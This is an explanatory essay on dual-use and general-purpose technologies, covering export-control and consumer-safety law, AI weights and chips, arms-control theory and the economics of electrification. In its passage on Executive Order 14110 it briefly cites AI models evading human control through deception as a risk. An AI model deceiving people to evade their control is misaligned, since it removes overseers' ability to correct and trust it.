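# Dual-use general-purpose technologies and their geopolitical consequences, compared with ordinary consumer goods

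## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads across most sectors of an economy, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Governments have long watched some technologies of both kinds more closely than shoes or kitchen equipment, and in recent years they have had to decide whether to treat artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. Yusuf Mahmood writes in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) that AI is "no ordinary consumer product". Mahmood directs work on AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

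Mahmood's reasons are mostly military. He writes that AI systems can now find thousands of flaws in software that people had thought secure, and he expects them to speed up weapons research. He also wants the United States to be able to deploy the best AI across both its armed forces and its civilian economy. He uses neither the term "dual-use" nor the term "general-purpose", though his reasons rely on the first idea throughout and touch on the second. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, had already made the economic argument in its *America First AI Agenda* (2025), which calls AI a general-purpose technology that may soon matter as much as electricity to a nation's success. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, Waller, an analyst at the Center for Security Policy in Washington, draws the same contrast in different terms, calling AI a "strategic asset"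 and not a mere commercial product.

The claim is that states should treat AI as a matter of national power, and that the rules for household goods are inadequate for it, because AI has both military and civilian uses and spreads through nearly every part of an economy. A technology can have either property without the other. The properties do not themselves establish the policy conclusion, which depends on how each one affects relations between states and on whether consumer products really lack these properties.

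### Four working definitions

*Dual-use* usually describes an item that has both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a European think tank, takes this definition from international export-control practice. A gas centrifuge, for example, spins uranium in gaseous form to separate the lighter isotope, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier one. Operators can raise the lighter isotope's share to a few per cent for power-station fuel, or to about ninety per cent for a bomb. Some writers and some laws use "dual-use" more loosely, for anything that people can turn to good or to harm, which would include a bread knife.

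Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose* technology. Generators and motors kept improving for decades, and power reached factories, farms, offices and homes. Electricity also let engineers build things that had been impractical before, such as the domestic refrigerator. Economists often shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call a good or technology *strategic* only if competition with other states means it needs attention from the highest levels of the state. Firms and individual military services would not look after such assets well enough on their own. A summary of their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) contrasts the oil that fuels a country's navy with the cotton used in high-end fashion. Without oil, the navy could not leave port, which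 is a more serious problem for the state than a fashion house having a bad season.

An *ordinary consumer good* is a product that households buy for their own use and that governments regulate mainly through product-safety, liability and competition law. A toaster, for example, can burn its owner, and toaster makers can fix prices, but defence ministries do not track how many toasters rival countries have.

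These four properties overlap. Oil is both strategic and dual-use because it fuels tanks and family cars, and households buy it as petrol, just as they buy electricity. The centrifuge is dual-use, but it never spread through the wider economy as electricity did. Ding and Dafoe list computers among the dual-use technologies whose benefits spill over between the civilian economy and the armed forces. They also note that the M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon but not strategic, because most countries can easily build or buy one. Strategic significance can also change over time. Ding and Dafoe put electricity's period of high strategic significance, for the industrial great powers, at roughly 1890 to 1920, though it has stayed in use since. AI also fits more than one category. Households can subscribe to chatbots, so part of what AI companies sell can fairly be called a consumer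 product, and the dispute is over whether it is an ordinary one.

### Externalities and relative gains

Two ideas from economics and international relations help explain why a state might care who owns a technology at all.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. *What Are Externalities?*, Helbling's (2010) primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that prices leave externalities out. Large externalities are among the main reasons governments intervene in markets. Suppose a research project would cost a firm $10 million and earn it $8 million, while other firms that learned from the results would gain $5 million. The country would gain $3 million overall, but the firm would not do the research because it would lose $2 million.

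Railways had large benefits of this kind. According to Ding and Dafoe, in the United States between 1850 and 1890 they let workers move to where the jobs were, factories produce for larger markets, and food reach distant wholesalers. Railway companies could not charge for all of these benefits. Prices can also leave out costs. Before the First World War, Germany's explosives industry needed nitrates, which Germany bought from Chile, the source of almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. Each purchase could make commercial sense to the importer, but the price did not include the cost to Germany of losing the supply, which the British naval blockade then cut off.

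Toasters also have externalities, since one that catches fire may burn down the flat next door. But in the nitrate case, one country's loss was its enemy's advantage.

A state can judge a deal by *absolute* gains, which means whether the deal leaves it better off than before, or by *relative* gains, which means whether it gains more than the other side. For example, a trade agreement might raise one country's economy from 100 to 104 and another's from 80 to 90. Both grow, but the larger country's lead shrinks from 20 to 14. If its government expects to fight the smaller country some day, it may turn the agreement down.

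The Open University's course material *Relative gains* gives two reasons why governments might think like this. Both come from realism, the school of international relations that starts from the premise that no authority above states protects them. First, states must see to their own security, so they watch for what the political scientist Joseph Grieco calls "any erosion of their relative capabilities". Those capabilities include economic strength as well as weapons, since wealth can pay for a bigger or better army later. Second, if trade leaves one side needing the other more, the less dependent side can threaten to stop trading. China and the United States have both worried about their oil supplies for this reason.

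How much governments weigh relative gains depends on whom they are dealing with. Open University's *China and the USA* notes that many realists expect relative gains to matter greatly only in tense relationships, such as with a powerful and hostile rival. A government may consider a sale harmless if the buyer is an ally but not if the buyer is an adversary, even when the product and price are the same.

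### Two bodies of law

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. States coordinate some of their lists, notably through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries, but each state issues its own licences.

The American system shows how the parts fit together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), an agency of the US Commerce Department, regulates some less sensitive military items, commercial items that also have military or weapons-proliferation uses, and purely commercial items with no obvious military use. Before shipping anything, the exporter has to work through four questions:

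- **What is the item?** The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a five-character code, which depends on what the item is and on its technical characteristics. Police helmets and shields, for example, are 0A979.
- **Where is it going?** The exporter checks the code against a chart of countries. The same item may need a licence for one destination and none for another.
- **Who will receive it?** The government keeps lists of people and organisations that may not receive American exports, or may receive them only under licence.
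- **What will they do with it?** The rules forbid some end uses and restrict others, whatever the item.

Most products are not on the list. They fall into a residual category called EAR99, which consists generally of "low-technology consumer goods", according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*. These products usually need no licence, and a toaster bound for a shop in Toronto would be a typical case. But the law does not completely separate consumer goods from everything else, because the exporter might need a licence if the same toaster were going to a country under embargo or to a buyer on one of the government's lists.

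If the exporter does need a licence, the outcome depends on the policy that officials apply to that kind of application. They may apply a "presumption of denial", which means they start by assuming they will refuse, or case-by-case review, which means they weigh each application on its facts. The choice of policy can matter as much as the control list itself. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US government moved some advanced AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that included security and testing.

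Consumer-product law, by contrast, aims to prevent products from hurting the people who buy them or others nearby. In the United States the main regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026), a desk guide from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a small agency that monitors thousands of types of product, with a budget of about $151 million in 2024. The Commission develops safety standards to prevent harm, and the encyclopaedia article *United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* distinguishes mandatory standards from those that emerge through a voluntary process. Once a product is on sale, companies must by law tell the Commission when they learn of a defect that could seriously injure people, and a recall may follow.

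A recall is a small event compared with an embargo. In July 2026, Panasonic recalled about 11,480 toaster ovens in the United States because the insulation on the power cord could be inadequate, and offered buyers a refund (CPSC, *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards*, 2026). Recalls also rely a good deal on customers to respond. CPSC's *Low Return Rate Prompts Second Notice* (1991) concerned 8,857 Toastmaster toasters, some of which had a faulty switch that could leave the heating elements on. A year after the first warning, owners had returned seven per cent of them.

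The remaining part is liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product sue the manufacturer for damages. In most American states, the person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to design safer products before any regulator steps in. In the previous section's terms, liability puts some of the cost of accidents back into the product's price.

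Product safety law and export control law can both apply to one product. A safety inspector checks whether the product works as it should, while an export official may worry about it because it works very well.

### Models, weights and chips

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on its parameters. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines these as the numerical values that a model learns. Most parameters are *weights*, which determine how strongly one part of the calculation influences the next. During *training*, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and software gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Using the finished model is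 called *inference*.

The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. Some developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its weights are published.

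*Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they perform many calculations at once. Shops sell GPUs for home computers, but according to CFG, companies design the latest AI chips specifically for training and link thousands of them together in data centres. An AI developer can own such a cluster or rent time on someone else's.

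Few companies can make these chips. The American firm Nvidia designs its own but has other companies manufacture them, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML produces them. CFG argues that a government that wants to restrict AI can control this hardware more easily than data, algorithms and finished models, because officials can trace chips, while the rest is effortless to copy and share.

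## What makes a technology dual-use

Definitions of "dual-use" differ mainly in which uses they count besides civilian ones. Export-control officials usually mean military use, while officials who oversee biological research mean harm of any kind. In 2023 the US government extended the term to AI models, using a definition closer to the one used in biological research oversight than to the one in its export rules.

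### Definitions in export law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". They include software and technical knowledge, as well as anything that can help someone make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export, and so does describing it over the telephone.

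American law defines "dual-use" in several ways. In the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the 2018 statute behind those regulations adds law enforcement to the non-civil uses. By that wording, a fingerprint scanner that only banks and police forces use would be dual-use. Elsewhere in the U.S. Code, the rules on military procurement describe dual-use products as those able to meet both military and nonmilitary requirements. Procurement officers may welcome such products because the armed forces can buy them from commercial suppliers.

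The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement need a narrower test because they have to agree on a list. Dual-use goods belong on it if they are "major or key elements" in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities, according to the Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). The states also consider whether buyers could get the item from non-member countries, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly. Socks would fail most of these tests, even though armies need them. The criteria for the stricter "sensitive" list rule out materials and components in general commercial use.

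The US State Department controls most weapons exports under a separate statute with stricter rules, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. But an item can need an export licence without having any military use. In Europe, exporters need permission to sell surveillance equipment that buyers are likely to use for internal repression, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*.

### Research that could do harm

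Biologists use the term differently. The University of Illinois defines dual-use research as legitimate research whose results people can use "for benevolent or harmful purposes". This definition covers harm by anyone, whether a soldier, a terrorist or a disgruntled laboratory worker.

Much of biology fits that description, so American officials concentrate on a smaller category, "dual use research of concern". The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* gives the test from a federal policy of May 2024, which is whether someone could misapply the results, "with no, or only minor, modification", in a way that seriously threatens public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. In that policy, the US government counts risks to farming, food supplies and the economy as possible national security risks. President Trump ordered a change of approach in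 May 2025, and federal bodies will revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency.

The same work can be dual-use in one sense but not the other. Suppose a university laboratory discovers how a fungus could overcome the resistance bred into common varieties of wheat, and publishes the result. A biosecurity reviewer would worry that someone could use the knowledge to destroy harvests. An export official might have no say, because export-control regimes exempt "basic scientific research" and information in the "public domain". Conversely, a machine tool that can shape parts for both cars and missiles is a standard dual-use item in export law, but reviewers of biological research have no reason to look at it.

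The boundary of the research exception is disputed. In 2011 a team under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. American biosecurity advisers debated whether the paper would help someone start a pandemic. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He argued that the work was basic research and therefore exempt, but a Dutch court ruled against him in 2013.

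President Biden brought the broader sense into AI policy in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. To count as dual-use, it also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and either perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards.

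That definition does not mention armies. A model could qualify because a lone amateur might misuse it, or because of what the model itself might do.

The order also set a temporary threshold for reporting to the government, to be used until the Commerce Department worked out better technical criteria. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with models above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CFG points out that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not call any model "dual-use".

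### Spin-off, spin-on and joint development

According to Cammarano, in *Everything is Dual Use, This Substack Included*, policymakers in the 1950s used "dual use" approvingly, to describe the civilian benefits of military research. The term came to mean the danger that civilian technology would help someone build forbidden weapons only from the late 1970s. Both usages assume that technology moves between military and civilian use, but in opposite directions.

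*Spin-off* is the movement of technology from military to civilian use. After the Second World War, many Americans expected this to happen largely by itself, so that defence spending would also pay for better consumer products. In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks and colleagues argued instead that adapting military technology for commercial markets takes deliberate effort and money, and that in fields such as electronics commercial firms had often moved ahead of the armed forces.

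In *spin-on*, armed forces adopt civilian technology. For example, Alfred Nobel invented dynamite for mining in 1867, and armies soon adopted it. In *joint development*, people build a technology for both civilian and military use from the beginning. Cammarano's example is the postal network that the Habsburg emperor Maximilian I commissioned in the late fifteenth century. Its relays of horses between Innsbruck and Brussels carried both merchants' letters and orders for moving troops.

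Whether a technology begins in military or commercial use affects how much control a government has over it. If a defence ministry paid for a technology and kept it secret, officials can decide when to release it and in what form. They have much less say over a commercial product that is already on sale when its military value becomes clear.

Satellite navigation began under military control. The US Department of Defense started work on the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its own position and correct its clock. The satellites broadcast one encrypted signal for the armed forces and another that anyone can use.

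GPS was a military technology that led to civilian products, which the military then used itself. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, the Reagan administration promised to open GPS to civil aircraft once it was ready. The Pentagon did not want enemies to have a precise signal, so from 1990 it deliberately degraded the open one, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. But American forces did not have enough military receivers for the Gulf War, so they bought thousands of commercial ones. The Pentagon temporarily switched off the deliberate error so that its soldiers could use them.

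President Clinton ended the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals for good in May 2000. Civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight, and phone makers later made satellite navigation a standard feature.

American and European export controls still cover some satellite navigation receivers, including airborne ones that can navigate at more than 600 metres per second, which is over twice the speed of an airliner and roughly the speed of a missile. The European Union applies separate export rules to equipment for the restricted government service of Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Phone and missile receivers work on the same principle, but regulators distinguish them by speed and by access to protected signals.

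### If almost everything is dual-use

Phones and postal horses raise the possibility that nearly every technology has some military use, which would make the label "dual-use" uninformative. Cammarano argues this by looking for exceptions. He uses innovation researcher Jordi Molas-Gallart's 1997 grid, which sorts technologies by where they came from and where people use them, and tries to fill the box for technologies that began as civilian and stayed civilian. His best candidates are the Finnish sauna and the bicycle, but the bicycle fails because bicycle infantry units served in the First World War.

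The objection is right about the label "dual-use" on its own. But the Wassenaar states already ask whether an item is a key element of military capability, so its presence on their list is informative. Cammarano also rejects the conclusion that governments should give up on rules, comparing it to abolishing toxicology because any food is poisonous in a large enough dose. If rules should depend on degree, as toxicity depends on dose, someone has to specify what to measure.

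In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies by treaty but not others. They accept that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and they replace the yes-or-no label with two scales, which they call distinguishability and integration.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It has four attributes:

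- **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and materials. Some of the germs that matter for both medicine and weapons are visible only under a microscope.
- **Development pathways.** Civilian and military versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from such different ones that switching would be expensive.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s, the superpowers launched space rockets from large sites above ground and kept nuclear missiles in underground silos.
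- **Conversion speed.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes months, other states have time to notice.

When the attributes point in different directions, the researcher has to judge which one matters most. Low distinguishability creates a *detection* problem. If weapons factories and civilian factories look alike from outside, a state that signs a treaty will want inspectors inside its rival's factories to check that they are not making weapons.

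*Integration* is how widely and deeply a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for instance, but civilians use it for little more than setting off avalanches safely.

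High integration creates a *disclosure* problem, because inspectors learn much more than they came to check. Under a treaty limiting armed drones, an inspector in a commercial drone factory could confirm that it was not building armed ones, but might also learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war, which buildings to bomb to stop that production, and how the company designs its power systems. A state might refuse such a visit even if it did not intend to cheat.

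The two problems are most serious together, because detection requires closer inspection and the risk of disclosure makes close inspection dangerous. When both are severe, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which states reject almost every possible agreement.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970. States can check limits from a distance and risk little if they allow inspections. | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections, but can tolerate them. |
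| Many uses | Naval vessels. Inspections would reveal too much, but states can manage without them. | Satellites and spacecraft since 1970. States need inspections and cannot tolerate them. |

### Evidence from arms control

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for weapons. Their list has 24, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They split five of these into two periods because the technology changed so much, which gives 29 episodes. They wrote a case study of each episode, scored the technology high or low on each scale, and examined what happened when states tried to limit it. They also checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

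The results fit the theory well. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance. In the other three cells, Vaynman and Volpe record agreements in 21 of 24 episodes, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries.

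A count alone cannot show that the technology was responsible, since states also sign or reject treaties because of who is in power and how bad their relations are. Technologies that moved from one cell to another provide more persuasive evidence.

Space rockets and long-range missiles became easier to tell apart between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but had reported in 1962 that the space and missile programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities". The United States therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and missiles were kept in silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles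 in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Other scholars give more credit to better spy satellites, as Vaynman did in an earlier article with Andrew Coe. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts, in a 1971 estimate, attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets and said little about better cameras. This supports their account of why the dual-use problem faded, but it does not rule out that satellites helped too. The superpowers also had stronger reasons to want a deal after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

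Space technology became more dual-use over time. In the 1960s satellites were few and specialised, and the superpowers agreed in the Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, with no provision for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or wreck it. Both superpowers' armed forces depended on satellites for many more tasks, and companies had begun to sell satellite services. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian but could not find a way to prove harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the detection problem, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

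The state of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union alone cannot explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on satellites, since it was the same for both. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the satellite talks had already stalled by then, and in June of that year the two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles. In 1987 they agreed to highly intrusive inspections in a treaty on shorter-range missiles but still failed to agree on satellites.

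Civilian and military uses are at least as hard to tell apart in nuclear technology as in space technology. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs, and a civilian programme gives a country most of what it needs to build a weapon. Yet under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities.

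Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's isolation. Nuclear plants are expensive, have few uses, and usually stand apart from other military and industrial sites. An inspector who sees everything in one learns a lot about the country's ability to build a bomb but very little about its tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they meant nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

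Naval arms control is an example of how states handle the opposite combination. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without requiring inspections. Heavy guns and armour are hard to hide, and intelligence services could judge from outside a shipyard what was being built inside. When states did need inspectors for widely used weapons, they restricted where the inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspection teams could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

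### How far to trust the coding

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of their 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. These scores are less impressive than objective measurements would be, because Vaynman and Volpe judged the episodes themselves. But they published their scoring rules and case studies, so others can check the scores.

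Some of their judgements look generous. They treat early firearms as neutral evidence because states had other reasons not to want limits, but they count motor vehicles as strong support. They list attempts to negotiate limits on drones, cyber weapons and satellites, but none on motor vehicles. States may never have wanted a treaty on motor vehicles, in which case the lack of one is not evidence about inspections.

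A bigger difficulty is how Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical and biological technology. Both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration, in biotechnology's case since 1953. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology with the niche technologies, where they expect agreements with inspections, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The outcomes fit this classification, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. But identical scores cannot explain different outcomes, so something else must have made the difference. If biotechnology moved to the niche cell, the dead zone would still contain four technologies without a single agreement, although one of them, motor vehicles, is a doubtful case.

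Events could test the theory. China seems unwilling to discuss limits until its arsenal catches up with the American one. If it catches up, Vaynman and Volpe would expect talks on long-range missiles to be more likely to succeed than talks on cyber weapons or spacecraft, even if both governments wanted to limit all three.

They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, which states would refuse because the same AI could be running in many other weapons and commercial products. They therefore expect efforts to control the technology to face "insurmountable challenges".

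This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their data set excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They believe most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and states have signed no treaties limiting them. But they acknowledge that states had little to gain from such treaties, so the lack of treaties does not show that inspections were the obstacle. The forecast also depends on inspectors having to examine software. CFG describes proposals for AI chips that could report their location or be switched off remotely, which would let inspectors check hardware instead, though no chips had these features when CFG wrote in 2024.

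Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments set rules for behaviour where they cannot limit possession of a technology. For example, two states might agree not to attack each other's power grids with AI. Neither would have to count the other's models or open its own laboratories, but each would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

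## What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists developed the idea of a general-purpose technology to explain why a few inventions seem to have driven growth for decades while most had a limited effect. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, which circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. Later writers have mostly kept the paper's three criteria, though they disagree about which technologies meet them.

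### The three criteria

The criteria for a general-purpose technology are *scope for improvement*, *pervasiveness* across most sectors of the economy, and *complementary innovation*. Complementary innovation means that the technology makes research more productive in the sectors that use it, but those sectors also have to invent things of their own, or reorganise their work, before they get the full benefit.

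*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The light bulb led to little complementary innovation, so it raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level but stopped rising. The dynamo raised growth for much longer because it led to so many further inventions.

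### Why firms invest too little

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of how a general-purpose technology develops, one firm supplies the technology and several sectors apply it. The supplier chooses how much to spend on the technology's quality, *z*, and each sector *a* chooses how much to spend on its own related technology, *T<sub>a</sub>*. The central assumption is that each kind of spending raises the return on the other. For example, a better electric motor is worth more to a factory designed around motors, and redesigning a factory that way brings a higher return when motors are better.

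The supplier earns money only by selling the technology, so its customers keep part of the gain from its research. The customers do not keep the whole gain from their own research either, because that research makes the technology worth more to them, which lets the supplier sell more of it or charge more for it. Each side bears the full cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for the economy. Low spending by one side also lowers the return on the other's research, which makes the shortfall worse.

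The sectors also affect one another. If printers redesign their plants to use electric motors, the supplier has more reason to improve the motors, and textile mills benefit from the improvements too. Nobody pays the printers for this benefit, so it is an externality.

An example with invented numbers shows how a project to develop a general-purpose technology can fail. Suppose a firm could develop a better motor for $52 million, and the printing, textile, flour milling and shipbuilding industries could use it. In each industry, the motor would be worth $10 million in the existing factories, or $30 million if the owners redesigned them. Redesign would cost $12 million in shipbuilding and $8 million in each of the other industries. It would be worth nothing without the new motor. The motor maker and its customers would split the gains evenly.

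If everyone invested, the gains would be $120 million and the costs $88 million, leaving a surplus of $32 million. But the shipbuilders would choose not to redesign, because they would make $3 million if they did (half of $30 million, less the $12 million cost) and $5 million if they bought the motor without redesigning. The other three industries would redesign, since that would earn them $7 million each instead of $5 million. The motor maker could expect $15 million from each of those three and $5 million from the shipbuilders, or $50 million in total. Developing the motor would cost $2 million more than that, so the firm drops the project and nobody gains anything.

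If the shipbuilders promised to redesign, the project would go ahead, and even they would be better off than with no motor. But once the motor existed, they could make $2 million more by breaking their promise. A binding contract would help, but firms can hardly write one for an invention whose uses nobody has worked out yet.

A large customer that commits early can also break the deadlock, and in the United States that customer has often been the armed forces. According to the encyclopaedia article *General purpose technology*, the economist Vernon Ruttan studied how military procurement affected American technology and identified six general-purpose technologies that it helped to develop, including computers. Military funding is not essential, however. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) points out that steam engines and electricity both began as commercial ventures.

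### The dynamo and the factory

By the late 1980s American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity was growing slowly. In *The dynamo and the computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation based on the history of electricity. He argued that the productivity gains of the early twentieth century were a delayed effect of the dynamo, which had come into use in the 1880s.

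In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the drive shaft, even if they belonged elsewhere in the production process. At first, factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts. This did little for productivity, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar.

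The larger gains came when engineers gave each group of machines, and later each machine, its own motor. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) lists several of these gains: factories lost less power in transmission, working conditions improved, workers had better control of their machines, and owners could extend a plant gradually. Managers could also arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them. According to *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey), this layout, together with machine tools that could cut pre-hardened steel, prepared the way for Ford's assembly line.

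Electrification took about four decades to produce a surge in American manufacturing productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates that surge to the years after the First World War. Steam was slower, and its effect on British growth peaked about a century after James Watt's engine.

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a new technology spends a lot on training, new procedures and new business models, and that national accounts record most of this poorly. In the early years, the firm seems to use more labour and money for the same output because it is building assets that the accounts mostly miss. Later, when those assets pay off, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

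David's account fits the United States better than it fits some other countries. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It finds no general productivity boost as electric power spread, and the gains varied widely between economies. Computers may not fit the pattern perfectly either. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares them with steam and electricity and concludes that computers' contribution to American growth was already relatively large before 1995, when many economists thought it had yet to appear.

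These findings count against models that predict a slump followed by a surge, such as the one in Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. They are weaker evidence against the definition, which does not include growth rates. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give the example of lasers, which shops, hospitals and astronomers all use and which made many other inventions possible. Lasers meet their criteria for a general-purpose technology but never disrupted the economy, because firms could use them without reorganising very much.

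### Measuring breadth with patents

If a technology is pervasive, inventors in many fields should build on it. Patents offer a way to check, because a patent has to cite the earlier patents on which it builds. Economists therefore look at which fields the later citations come from, and summarise the answer in a *generality index*:

*G<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>2</sup>

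Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of patent *i*'s citations that come from field *j*. Suppose a patent on a type of loom receives ten citations, nine from textiles and one from mechanical engineering. Its index is 1 − (0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>), or 0.18. A patent on an electric switch also receives ten citations, two from each of five fields. Its index is 1 − (5 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>), or 0.80.

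The index is biased against patents with few citations, since a patent with three citations cannot reach more than three fields. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the score by *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of citations. The loom patent then scores 0.20 and the switch patent 0.89. The corrected score is the chance that two of the patent's citations, picked at random, come from different fields.

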